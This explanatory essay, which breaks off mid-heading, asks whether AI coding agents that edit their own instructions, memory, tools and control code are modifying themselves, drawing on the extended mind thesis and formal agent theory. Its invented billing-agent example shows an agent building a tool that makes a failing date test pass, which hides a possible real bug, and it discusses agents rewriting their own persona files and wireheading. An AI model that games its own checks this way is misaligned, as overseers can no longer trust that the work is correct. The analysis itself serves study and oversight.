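# When AI agents rewrite their own scaffolding, memory and tools: is it self-modification?

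## What an AI agent is made of and which parts it can rewrite

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model opens files, runs commands, reads the results and chooses the next step, sometimes for hours, until it has finished a task. Most agents in use in 2026 run on a model that neither they nor their users can alter, but they can alter much of what surrounds it. Many now routinely keep notes, write small programs for later use and edit the instructions they start from. Whether such an agent is modifying *itself* depends on which parts belong to the agent.

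### Weights, context window and scaffold

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns input into output. A developer sets the weights by training the model, which means adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs improve, and then usually stops. A model is called frozen if its weights do not change during the period under discussion.

The model works on the text in its context window, which includes the instructions, the conversation so far, the contents of any files the agent has opened, and the results of its commands. The window has a limited size, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Anthropic documents windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens for Claude Code, its coding agent. When a session ends, the window empties, and the model starts the next session with the same weights and no record of what happened. *Self-Improvements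 in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that improve themselves, calls the model "stateless" for this reason.

So something outside the model has to store memories and, because the model only produces text, carry out actions. The scaffold, which many papers and companies call the harness, is everything around the model that makes it an agent: instructions, a memory store, tools and control code. When the model outputs a command, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again.

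A model with frozen weights can still behave differently from one day to the next, because its output also depends on the text in its context window. If the scaffold loads a file at the start of each session and somebody edits that file overnight, the same weights receive different text in the morning and can produce different actions.

Changing a model's surroundings can greatly change the task it faces, even if the model stays the same. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers move work out of the model and into its surroundings. It borrows an observation from Donald Norman's writing on cognitive artifacts that a shopping list replaces a hard recall problem with an easy recognition problem, without enlarging anyone's memory. The review's own example is an agent that must add a feature to a large body of code. Without outside help, the model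 has to keep the layout of the code, the team's conventions and the state of the work inside one fragile prompt. With a project memory, written procedures and well-defined tools, it can look most of this up.

### The notation: Σ changes, θ stays fixed

Ren and colleagues write an agent at time $t$ as a pair, and then split the second member of the pair into four:

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, T_t, g_t)$$

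$\theta$ (theta) stands for the weights and $\Sigma$ (sigma) for the scaffold. Inside the scaffold, $p$ is the prompt (the standing instructions); $m$ is memory, along with the rules for retrieving and updating it; $T$ is the set of tools and the interfaces for calling them; and $g$ is the remaining control code, which covers routing, scheduling and safety constraints. The scaffold therefore contains some of the code that limits the agent, as well as the agent's memory.

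The agent acts according to a policy, $\pi_{\theta,\Sigma}(a \mid X_t)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in a passing state $X_t$. The passing state holds half-finished plans and other short-term working material, and the scaffold normally discards it after the task. Ren and colleagues deliberately leave it out of the agent's configuration, $A$. A long conversation may well make an agent behave oddly by its fortieth turn, but on their account this changes only $X$, whereas saving a note for later sessions changes $A$.

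Rewriting the scaffold around a frozen model then looks like this, in slightly shortened form:

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = U(\Sigma_{1:t}, E_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$$

Here $E_t$ is something the agent produced by running, such as a critique of its last attempt or a proposed edit, and $U$ is the mechanism that commits it to the scaffold. The material must come from the agent's own activity, and the change must outlast the task. A programmer who edits the instruction file by hand also moves the agent from one $\Sigma$ to another, but that edit fails the first condition. The parts of $\Sigma$ that the agent itself has written or changed are its self-built scaffold. A deployed pair is a model $\theta$ together with the $\Sigma$ it runs in at a given time, so two customers of the same model can be running quite different pairs.

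Ren and colleagues point out that edits to $\Sigma$ have no direct counterpart in classical reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. That training changes how the system chooses from a fixed set of possible actions. A new tool adds actions to that set, and a new memory rule changes what the system observes before it chooses. They also consider scaffold edits typically faster, easier to undo and more dependent on context than changes to the weights.

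### Instructions

Claude Code keeps its standing instructions in a plain text file called CLAUDE.md. One such file can sit in the project folder, where it holds things like build commands and coding conventions and is shared with the whole team through version control, which programmers use to share and track files. Another can sit in the user's home directory, where it applies to all of that user's projects and isn't shared with colleagues. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* names the user as the author of these files, which is usually the case, but the agent can write them too. A user can ask the agent to add a rule, or run a set-up command that has the agent draft the entire file from the code it finds. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) suggests a prompt that has the agent search the user's last 50 sessions for repeated corrections and turn them into CLAUDE.md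 rules.

Claude Code reads the project and user files in full at the start of every session. Anthropic treats their contents as context, not enforced configuration, so the model tends to follow the rules in them but isn't guaranteed to.

OpenClaw, an open-source gateway that connects a coding agent to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Discord, gives the agent more freedom to edit its own instructions. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by a research group at Northeastern University, describes OpenClaw agents as persistent assistants that have their own files and memory and install the tools they need. The standard template for the operating instructions, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, tells the agent to update that file, its tool notes or the relevant skill whenever it learns a lesson. A second file covers persona, tone and boundaries, and its template, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, ends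 with "This file is yours to evolve." OpenClaw loads both files at the start of every session, and the user can open either one in a settings panel. The persona template also tells the agent to inform the user of any change to that file, but the agent may rewrite this instruction too.

### Memory

Claude Code keeps the agent's own notes separate from the instructions. This feature, called "auto memory", is on by default for sessions on the user's own machine. The agent records the user's preferences, corrections, project decisions and pointers to outside information, but skips anything it can derive from the code. Each project has its own folder of notes on the user's computer, which is not shared with colleagues on other computers. The folder contains an index file and a separate file for each memory. At the start of each conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes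 of the index, whichever comes first, and the agent opens the other files when it needs them. The user can read, edit or delete all of the notes with an ordinary text editor.

Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but exempts memory files from this clean-up. A note can therefore outlast the transcript of the session that produced it, which matters to anyone trying to reconstruct a change later.

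OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes memories in the background after a session goes idle. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, as the page stood in May 2026, the feature is off until the user enables it. Codex then extracts what looks useful from the session, redacts secrets and stores the result in local files for future sessions. The user can inspect these files, though OpenAI advises against hand-editing them as the main means of control. The user can also assign the extraction to a different model from the default one. The notes are then self-written only in a looser sense, because one model may be writing what another will read.

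OpenClaw splits memory into raw daily logs and a curated long-term file. Its template restricts the long-term file to private chats with the owner, because personal details in it could leak to strangers in a group. The same agent therefore runs with a smaller $m$ in group chats than in private chats with its owner.

### Tools and skills

A skill is a saved package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a type of task. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures what skills contribute, describes a loading routine that the main coding agents broadly share. At the start of a session, the scaffold puts only the name and short description of each installed skill into the context window. It loads the body of a skill only after the model judges from the description that the skill applies. A large library therefore takes up little of the context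 window, but the agent may never load a badly described skill.

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers, 103 of them from 2026, and found six structurally different things called skills. Most are text or code, but one is an adapter, a small set of trained weights that attaches to a model. An agent that acquires this kind of skill has therefore changed its weights, $\theta$, and not just $\Sigma$. From here on, "skill" refers only to files.

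Hermes, a released agent from Nous Research, can rewrite its own skills, which are stored as readable text files in a folder in the user's home directory. Nous Research's *Skills System* documents a tool that the agent uses to create, patch and delete them. The system prompt includes an instruction to record any non-trivial workflow for reuse. In practice, the agent does this when it has worked out a procedure of several steps, found a way past an error, or been corrected by the user. A background review after a turn can also write skills.

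By default Hermes writes all of this without asking. Users can switch on an approval gate, which holds each proposed change until they have looked at the differences and accepted or rejected them. Users can also point Hermes at a folder that several AI tools share, and if the folder is writable, the agent's edits reach those other tools too. More generally, Li notes that an agent with a changing skill library both chooses what to read and changes the store that future agents will read from.

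### Control code

Control code determines what happens between calls to the model, including whether to try again, how to divide the work, and which results to pass on. People have written most of this code, but since late May 2026 Claude Code has been able to write some of it through a feature Anthropic calls dynamic workflows and describes as Claude writing "its own harness on the fly".

For a large job, such as moving 500 files to a new format, the agent writes a script in JavaScript. The script launches many subagents (instances of the agent, each with its own context window) and holds the loops, branching and intermediate results that would otherwise fill up one conversation. It can also set which model each subagent uses. In the survey's terms, a newly written $g$ then selects among several frozen $\theta$s.

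According to Anthropic's documentation, the script from every run is saved in a file under the session's directory, where the user can read it or compare it with an earlier run's script. The user can save a good script as a command, either in the project folder, where everyone who copies the project gets it, or in the home directory, where only that user has it. The command runs when someone calls it by name, not automatically at start-up. Depending on the permission settings, Claude Code may show the planned phases before a run and let the user inspect the raw script. In non-interactive use, that prompt never appears, and general permission rules apply to the launch instead.

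These scripts run on top of Claude Code. The subagents' actions still go through the same permission checks and sandboxing as any other action in the session, so the agent is writing control code that runs inside a layer Anthropic wrote. Some research systems can rewrite more of themselves, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own source code.

### A running example

In this invented example, which describes none of the products above, a small company uses a coding agent to work on its billing software.

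In session one, a test of invoice dates fails. The agent discovers that the test passes if the computer's clock is set to UTC, the world's reference time, and saves a note that the test fails outside UTC and the billing code is fine. In session two, the scaffold loads the note. The agent skips the investigation and writes a reusable tool that sets the clock to UTC, runs the tests and restores the original setting. In session three, it adds a line to its own start-up instructions telling it to always run the tests through this tool.

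With subscripts for versions, the scaffold has gone through four states:

$$(p_0, m_0, T_0, g_0) \to (p_0, m_1, T_0, g_0) \to (p_0, m_1, T_1, g_0) \to (p_1, m_1, T_1, g_0)$$

The weights $\theta$ and the control code $g_0$ have not changed. Each of the agent's three edits looked sensible when it made them, and from session four on it never sees the test fail. This saves the company a few minutes a day if the note was right. But if customers in other time zones really are getting misdated invoices, the agent has arranged its work so that the bug cannot show up.

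### The question

Self-modification is an old ambition in computing, and the older versions were more thorough. Ren and colleagues trace it through EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules while its user pruned the bad ones, to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine of 2003. The Gödel Machine was a theoretical program that could rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searched for proofs, once it had proved that the rewrite would raise its expected reward. The billing agent makes its changes without such a proof, and it cannot change $\theta$.

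In their survey, Ren and colleagues nonetheless class edits like the agent's as "direct, action-level self-modification", a choice of definition they do not defend against alternatives. Zhou and colleagues more cautiously treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as a design choice that affects performance, and they take no position on what the agent really is.

So the question has two parts: is this self-modification, and does the answer matter for oversight?

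People give four answers to the first part of the question. The first is that the scaffold is part of the agent, much as a notebook that someone always consults might be part of that person's memory, so the billing agent has modified itself three times. The second is that only a change to the weights counts, and everything else is equipment. The third draws on biology, where organisms change their surroundings and so change the selection that acts on them. On this view, the agent has built a niche that now shapes it. The fourth is that self-modification comes in degrees, so saving a note and rewriting a control loop involve different amounts of it.

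The second part matters because some rules and tests depend on where the agent ends. The clearest examples are rules that count the computing power spent on training, which apply to $\theta$ and don't cover an agent's edits to a file. How much these rules leave out is partly an empirical question, and depends on whether a self-built scaffold makes an agent noticeably more capable and whether it can make the agent less safe.

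## The view that the scaffold is part of the agent

The best argument for counting the scaffold as part of the agent is the extended mind thesis, which predates large language models by about two decades. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that a human mind can include objects outside the body, such as a notebook, when those objects play the right role in the person's thinking.

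### Otto, Inga and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers begin with the video game Tetris, in which a player has to judge whether a falling shape will fit a slot. Rotating the shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Finding and pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 300, and players often press the button just to see whether the shape fits. If a player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the button does, most people would call the implant's work part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work and differs only in being outside the player's head.

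The general rule they draw from this, now known as the parity principle, is that if some part of the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it went on inside the head, then it is part of the thinking.

Their main example extends the rule from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there too. Everyone agrees that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. Saying that Otto only believed the address was in the notebook would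 add a step about the notebook to every explanation of what he does, and nobody adds such a step about Inga's memory.

They then imagine a Twin Otto who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but whose notebook lists the museum on 51st Street. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and nothing inside the two men explains why they go to different places.

Such a twin is imaginary for a person, but AI agents often have real ones. Suppose two copies of the billing agent have the same weights and are working on the same code. One has a note that the date test fails outside UTC and the billing code is fine. The other has the same note, except that the second half reads "suspect the date conversion". The next morning, the first agent sets the clock and moves on, while the second opens the date code. The weights can't explain this difference because they are identical.

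Clark and Chalmers also extend their argument from belief to the self, which matters more here. If standing beliefs help make a person who they are, and some of Otto's standing beliefs are in his notebook, then Otto himself is a system made up of a body and a notebook. If the agent's notes are part of it in the same way, then it changed itself when it wrote them. By the same reasoning, Otto modifies himself whenever he writes down an address, and Inga does whenever she learns one, so anyone who takes this view has to accept that much self-modification is as ordinary as learning.

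### The billing agent's note and Otto's notebook

Only some of the things a person consults can be part of that person's mind. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case: he uses it constantly, can reach it easily, trusts it automatically, and consciously endorsed its contents at some point in the past. They expect the word "belief" to fit less well as these features disappear, with no sharp cutoff.

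**Constant use.** Otto rarely acts without checking the notebook when it could be relevant. The billing agent meets this condition more fully than Otto, who has to take the notebook out of his pocket, because the scaffold puts the note in its context window at the start of each session. But this is only true of notes that load automatically. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) had agents help plan a trip. The user stated five requirements early on, and the agents could see only the last four messages. Without any way of saving the requirements, the agents recalled none of them. With tools for saving and recalling facts, the four models tested recalled an average of between 3.6 and 4.8. These agents saved 7 to 17 items in a run but read the store only once, and every requirement they missed in those runs was in the store but not among the eight items returned. Khan and Lipizzi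 conclude that a fast store makes memory available, while the surrounding code determines whether the agent consults it. But their instructions told the agents to recall facts only when the user asked for them, so the single reading is weak evidence of how often an agent would consult the store without such instructions.

**Easy access.** Khan and Lipizzi also turn this condition into a number. Suppose memory may take up at most a share $\beta$ of the agent's time, a reasoning step takes $r$ seconds and a lookup costs $c$ seconds. The agent can then afford

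$$f_{\max} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{r}{c}$$

lookups per step. With $\beta = 0.1$ and one-second steps, a store running inside the agent's own program allows about 950, and a typical cloud database allows 0.36, or roughly one lookup every three steps. A note already in the context window costs no lookup at all. A note in a file that the agent has to open costs an extra call to the model, which takes about a second. That is nearer to Otto leafing through paper, which Khan and Lipizzi class as extended long-term memory and not as working memory. The billing note passes either way, since Clark and Chalmers ask only for ready access, and they explicitly allow for a slow link.

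**Automatic trust.** In session two the agent read the note and skipped the investigation, so it trusted the note completely. Whether agents usually do this seems to depend on what the model already knows. In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) had GPT-4o-mini look up values in a paged store with an index. When the values were random strings, the model relied on the index even after Mainen scrambled it, and its accuracy on 500 items fell from 94% to 58%. When the entries were encyclopedia facts that the model already knew, it often ignored the pages and answered from its training. With 200 such entries and a two-level index, it got 27% right, and 22 of 30 runs used up their token allowance.

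No model learned about this company's invoice test in training, so the billing note is more like the random strings, and no prior knowledge competes with it. A note about a popular software library might be easier to ignore. Mainen tried the familiar material only on GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than the agents of late 2026, so the experiment shows that models can ignore their notes but not how often current models do.

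**Past endorsement.** The agent wrote the note after watching the test pass, which looks like endorsement, but nobody knows whether it was conscious. This may not matter, because Clark and Chalmers themselves doubt that past endorsement is required. People might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without endorsing them.

Dropping the condition altogether would be a mistake, because a line that an attacker slips into the notes file would then count as the agent's belief just as much as a line the agent wrote. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto believes the entries in a notebook that somebody has tampered with, and they leave the question open. Somebody asking about *self*-modification has to answer it, because whether a change is self-modification depends on who made it. It is better to drop "consciously" and keep the requirement that the entry came from the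 agent's own activity. The billing note meets this requirement, but a note that Codex assigned a different model to extract meets it less clearly.

### Tools and control code

The four conditions concern beliefs, but two of the billing agent's three edits were not notes. The tool that sets the clock to UTC is a procedure, so the Tetris button is a better comparison. The agent worked out the steps itself in session one, and the tool has carried them out since session two. If the steps were part of the agent's problem-solving when it reasoned through them in its context window, the parity principle gives no reason to stop counting them once they are stored in a file. The same reasoning applies to a script that holds loops and intermediate results the agent would otherwise have to track in conversation.

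The parity principle is less helpful for tools that do things no model could do in its context window. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a "second wave" of extended-mind theorists who no longer require a tool to do something the brain could do. In their view, a tool can extend thinking by complementing the brain, provided that the combined process would be different without it. That covers nearly any tool an agent builds, and probably many things it doesn't build, such as the computer's file system. Critics object that something can be closely coupled to a mind without being part of it, and the philosopher Kim Sterelny treats extended minds as a special case of how organisms build supportive surroundings. These criticisms become harder to answer as the definition gets wider.

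### Artifacts as memory: the formal version

So far the argument has relied on judgements about what counts as playing "the same role". In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) replace these judgements with something measurable. They study reinforcement learning agents that receive an observation before each action, and ask whether features of the environment can stand in for memory inside the agent.

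An artifact, in their definition, is an observation that guarantees something about the past. Observation $o$ is an artifact of a different observation $o'$ if an agent that sees $o$ now must have seen $o'$ earlier:

$$P(O_{t'} = o' \mid O_t = o) = 1 \quad \text{for some } t' < t$$

In their example, Alice folds down the corner of a page when she stops reading. Whenever she sees a folded page, she must have seen it unfolded earlier, and she can infer this from the fold instead of remembering it.

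The Artifact Reduction Theorem makes this precise. Let $H$ be a history of $m$ observations, with the actions taken between them, that contains at least one artifact. Then there is a shorter history $H'$, with $m-1$ observations, that is just as useful for predicting what comes next:

$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H')$$

The proof deletes the earlier observation that the artifact refers to. By the chain rule for mutual information, the loss is $I(O_{t+1}; O_{t-k} \mid H')$, which measures how much the deleted observation reduces uncertainty about the next one when everything else, $H'$, is known. The loss is zero because the artifact is still in $H'$ and already determines the deleted observation. Each further artifact allows one more observation to be deleted without loss, provided that it refers to a different one. The proof also requires the artifact to determine when the earlier observation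 occurred, which a dated note does but a folded page in an ordinary book does not.

Strictly, the billing note is not an artifact, because it makes the past likely but not certain. A language model can record something that never happened, and a colleague can edit the file. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that certainty is a strong requirement and leave weaker guarantees to later work. The more important mismatch is that only part of the note reports something the agent observed. An artifact can record an observation such as "The test passes in UTC", but "The billing code is fine" is a conclusion, which the theorem does not cover, and it is the part of the note that will be at fault if the billing agent goes wrong.

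To measure how much memory an agent has moved outside itself, Martin and colleagues compare an environment $\xi$ that contains artifacts with a copy, $\xi'$, in which noise has made them unreliable. Suppose an agent with capacity $C$ (roughly, its number of learnable weights) reaches performance $P$ in $\xi$. It externalizes memory if no agent of the same design with the same or smaller capacity does as well in $\xi'$:

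$$C' \le C \;\Rightarrow\; P' < P$$

In a later talk of the same title, Martin (2026) added a second requirement, that at least one larger agent without the artifacts does no better than the smaller agent with them. The difference in size between those two agents is then an upper limit on the memory that the environment supplies.

### The grid-world experiments

The agents in the experiments had to find a hidden goal in a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Each cell showed a faint pattern of random dots, and an agent could see at most its own cell and the eight around it. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and sent the agent back to the start, so total reward is the number of times it got there. In some versions a path was visible on the floor. The simpler type of agent scored each possible action with a weighted sum of the pixels it saw, using between 16 and 576 weights per action. Martin and colleagues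 trained each version 30 times from different random starts, with these average total rewards:

| What the agent could see | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path eight steps too long | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Path that veers off before the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
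| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks, no path | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path visible, an agent with 16 weights per action reached the goal more than three times as often as an agent with 64 weights and no path, and did about as well as one with 400. Small neural networks also gained from the path, but by less. A three-layer network with 16 units per layer improved from 3,658 to 4,313.

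An agent with 256 weights and a random path beat an agent with 400 weights and no path. A random path leads nowhere useful, so the agents were not simply following lines on the floor. Landmarks had a similar effect. Presumably the marks helped the agents tell one patch of dots from another, and the agents learned from reward how valuable each mark was.

Martin and colleagues reduced the capacity of the simpler agents by cropping the image, so the agent with 16 weights saw only 4 by 4 pixels, while the largest saw 24 by 24. The small agents therefore had a narrower view as well as less memory, and the path may have partly made up for both. The neural networks all saw the full image, so their gains, though smaller, are better evidence that the path makes up for limited memory.

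The last row of the table is the closest to an agent that writes its own notes, because the agent left the trail itself, but it is also among the weaker results. With 256 weights, the agent with a trail beat the 400-weight agent without one, and the difference met the researchers' statistical test. But it led an agent of its own size without a trail by only 7,599 to 6,842, or about 1.4 standard errors. In the slides, Martin calls the definition "approximately satisfied" in a few of these cases.

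These agents were rewarded only for reaching the goal, and they left a trail unintentionally wherever they walked. Martin and colleagues consider this a finding in its own right, since memory can move into the environment without anyone designing it to. They list as an open question whether an agent can deliberately create artifacts that help it later. Coding agents do write notes on purpose, but the study did not measure how much model capacity such notes replace. The agents in the study were also tiny, with at most 576 weights per action, and their weights changed throughout the experiment as they learned to use the path. A frozen model must already have learned to use notes in training, and only the notes change afterwards.

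Even setting aside these limits, the experiments support only part of the argument. They make it credible that marks in the environment can play the same role as weights, which Clark and Chalmers needed, but they don't settle whether the marks are part of the agent. The paper's title places the memory "beyond the agent boundary", and a reader who thinks that only weights count could accept every result in the table and still deny that the memory is part of the agent.

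### Otto persists between readings

Otto is still Otto when he puts the notebook away, because he still has his habits, his wishes, his body and the knowledge that he owns a notebook. A model has nothing comparable between sessions, or even within one. As Mainen points out, it keeps no state from one step to the next except what the next input contains.

The case for counting the scaffold as part of the agent could be stronger than the case for counting the notebook as part of Otto. Without his notebook, Otto would be confused but still recognizable, whereas removing the billing agent's files would leave only the model, which many other customers also use. The scaffold contains everything that distinguishes this agent from theirs and connects Tuesday's session to Monday's.

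Chalmers has since reached a related conclusion about chatbots in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, which argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory thread. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a critical commentary, lists the rival candidates he considers: the model itself, the hardware running it, and a "virtual instance" spread over several machines. The commentary describes the question as interesting but says it leads to a dead end. A folder of notes holds much less than a full conversation, but it also connects one session to the next, so Chalmers's argument extends to it fairly naturally.

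The same difference can also count against the scaffold. Otto's notebook qualifies because it is constant in his life and because he endorsed it, and both conditions require someone who lasts from one reading to the next. If no such agent exists, the billing note looks more like a handover sheet that a worker on the next shift reads once and acts on. Clark and Chalmers say they would be much less ready to credit a person with a standing belief because of a guidebook consulted once. And if session one and session two are different agents, the first has modified the second's instructions, which isn't self-modification.

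A defender can answer that sleep doesn't turn Inga into somebody else, and that the weights and files together last from session to session. But this answer works only by assuming that the two make up one agent, which is what the argument was meant to prove. The problem gets worse if the company copies the folder to a second machine, because two agents then share a past and will start to diverge. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) proposes testing how an AI's autobiographical self changes when somebody edits, moves or branches its memory, and allows that two systems could have the same autobiographical self while remaining separate. *The Artificial Self* lists six workable ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including the weights, a single conversation and "a scaffolded system", and treats none as the only correct choice.

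On balance, the missing memory makes Otto a worse model for the agent, because it is harder to say that the agent *believes* its notes as Otto does. But it also makes the files more important by strengthening the claim that the agent would be a different one without them, and that claim is more useful for oversight.

### The deployed pair as the thing to assess

If the scaffold is part of the agent, then testing the model alone tests only part of the agent. A full test has to cover the deployed pair, $(\theta, \Sigma_t)$, and each rewrite produces a new pair. The billing agent has been four pairs in three sessions. A tester who examined it before session one would have seen it investigate a failing date test. From session four the agent never sees the test fail, so the earlier result was correct but no longer describes the agent the company is running.

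On this view, an agent that saves a note is still the same agent, just as Otto is still Otto after he writes down an address. Self-modification requires something that survives the change; otherwise, it would be replacement. But a test result applies only to the configuration tested, so it can go out of date while the agent continues under the same name.

An assessor also can't test the model and the scaffold separately and add up the results. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these become outdated when the model improves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to finish tasks too early as its context window filled up, so engineers added resets to the scaffold. That fix may not help a model without the same habit. Two copies of the same model and scaffold also diverge with use. *Memory-R2*, a paper on training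 agents that keep memories, explains that after two runs have written different memories, they are no longer starting from the same state, so comparing their results is unfair.

Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings could sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If the scaffold is part of a software agent, anyone who can write to its notes folder can change the agent without touching the weights. And if a team shares an instruction file through version control, one agent's edit changes every team member's agent.

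## The view that only a change to the weights counts

Someone who thinks only the weights count can describe the billing agent's three sessions without mentioning any change to the agent. A model read some text, wrote some text to a disk and later read it back. The same model read new text each time. On this view, calling that self-modification is like saying a calculator modifies itself when somebody types in a different sum.

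### A frozen model is one fixed function

A frozen model is a function $f_\theta$ that takes the contents of the context window and returns a probability for each possible output. The scaffold assembles those contents, $c$, from its stored files and the passing state $X$. Leaving aside anything the control code does afterwards, the policy of a deployed pair is

$$\pi_{\theta,\Sigma}(a \mid X) = f_\theta\big(a \mid c(\Sigma, X)\big)$$

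Saving a note changes $\Sigma$ and therefore $c$, but not $f_\theta$. When training ended, the weights already determined how the model would respond to a note about UTC or to any other text.

This argument has a formal precedent in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), which defines a policy as a function from an agent's whole history to its next action. The paper considers Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps estimates of how good each action is and updates them as rewards arrive. A Q-learning robot may turn left at a junction on Monday and right on Friday. The paper doesn't count this as self-modification, because the robot follows the same rule on both days (update the estimates this way, then choose). An agent that consults its notes also seems to follow one rule throughout.

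This reasoning excludes too much to support the weights-only view. In modern versions of Q-learning, a neural network produces the estimates, and learning changes the network's weights. If following one rule from histories to actions means that nothing has modified itself, then a network that trains itself hasn't either. Anyone who uses the argument to exclude notes has to explain why it doesn't also exclude changes to weights.

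The same difficulty comes up inside a frozen model. A program computes the model's output from two inputs: the weights $\theta$, which are numbers in a file, and the context window $c$. So "it is only a new input" is true of new weights as well. One can still claim that $\theta$ does far more than $c$ to determine behaviour, but that is a difference of degree.

### Interpreters and programs

A Python interpreter is a program that runs other programs. The same interpreter can run a payroll system or a chess game without being changed, so inspecting it alone would reveal almost nothing about what the computer was going to do. If a frozen model were like this, the fixed-function argument would be correct but useless.

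One way to make the comparison precise is to ask which policies a change of scaffold can reach while the weights stay the same:

$$\Pi_\theta = \{\pi_{\theta,\Sigma} : \Sigma \text{ is a possible scaffold}\}$$

This set would contain a single policy if the model ignored its scaffold completely. For a general-purpose interpreter, where programs play the role of scaffolds, it contains everything any program could do. The smaller the set, the more a tester learns from the weights alone.

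A language model is somewhere in between, because its training limits which instructions it follows. An interpreter executes any valid program exactly, whatever the program is for. A model usually follows the rules in its instruction file, but not always, and developers train models to decline some requests. A note telling the billing agent to forge invoices might therefore have no effect, whereas a Python script that forged them would run. A model's skill also limits what a note can do. If a weak model can't find a subtle bug, a note telling it to find one won't help unless the note explains how.

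But these limits apply to text that the model reads, and the billing agent's second edit was a tool, which the computer runs as an ordinary program. Training affected what the model wrote when it made the tool, but it has no influence on what happens between the call and the result. Control code is similar. So the weights probably constrain behaviour a good deal for notes and instructions, but for tools and control code the comparison is close to literal, since an actual interpreter runs them.

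### If every action counts, the term is empty

When an agent lists the files in a folder, the list enters its context window and affects what it does next. When it corrects a typo in billing code, it may read the corrected version a week later. Nearly everything an agent does changes something it may later observe. If that were enough for self-modification, almost every action would qualify, and the term would no longer distinguish one kind of action from another.

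Theorists of idealized agents have drawn this line before. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined an agent with unchangeable code but complete control over what it observes. It has a "delusion box", a program $d_t$ of its own choosing that converts each real observation $o^e_t$ into the one the agent receives:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

They argued that an agent seeking reward would use the box to give itself the maximum reward forever. An agent with a goal would produce the observations that mark the goal as achieved, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions would produce a sequence that is easy to predict. Only an agent that sought knowledge would mostly leave the box alone, since it can learn nothing about the outside world from observations it has made up. None of these agents has modified itself. Everitt and colleagues likewise state that wireheading,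 their term for subverting the evidence or reward that comes from the environment, is not a form of self-modification.

The billing agent's tool is a small delusion box that sits between the date test and the agent and makes a failing test pass. By this standard, the agent has interfered with its evidence but has not changed itself, which supports the weights-only view. By the same standard, an agent can seriously damage its own work without modifying itself.

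Supporters of a wider definition don't have to accept that everything counts. Ren and colleagues require that a change come from the agent's own activity and outlast the task, and listing files fails the second condition. The corrected typo is harder to exclude. It meets both conditions and is ruled out only because the billing code isn't part of $\Sigma$, and somebody has to decide what $\Sigma$ includes.

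Suppose that instead of saving a note, the agent had put a comment above the date test saying "fails outside UTC, billing code is fine". Any agent that opened the file would read the same claim and might well draw the same conclusion. The comment falls outside $\Sigma$ and the note falls inside it because the scaffold loads the note at the start of every session. That is a reasonable place to draw the line, since a note that always loads can affect every task. But some texts reach the model more reliably than others, so the line will look a little arbitrary near the edge. The triviality argument therefore shows that the wider definition needs a stated boundary, but it gives no reason to put that boundary around the weights.

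### Files can be read and deleted

The company's owner can open the notes folder, find the sentence about UTC and delete it within a minute. Nobody can do this with a habit that training has put into the weights, because it usually depends on many numbers at once, none of them labelled.

This is a good reason to worry less about a note than about a change to the weights, but it doesn't show that only a change to the weights is self-modification. A developer who has kept a copy of the old weights can restore them exactly by swapping files, but can't easily read the change, or remove one part of it and keep the rest.

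Theorists haven't treated permanence as part of the definition either. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes earlier programs from his group that rewrote their own policies. A checking routine periodically undid the rewrites that had not led to faster reward. Schmidhuber calls all these rewrites self-modifications, including the ones that the routine reversed. Whether deleting a note brings back the old behaviour matters more to the view that self-modification comes in degrees.

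### Being coupled to a mind and being part of it

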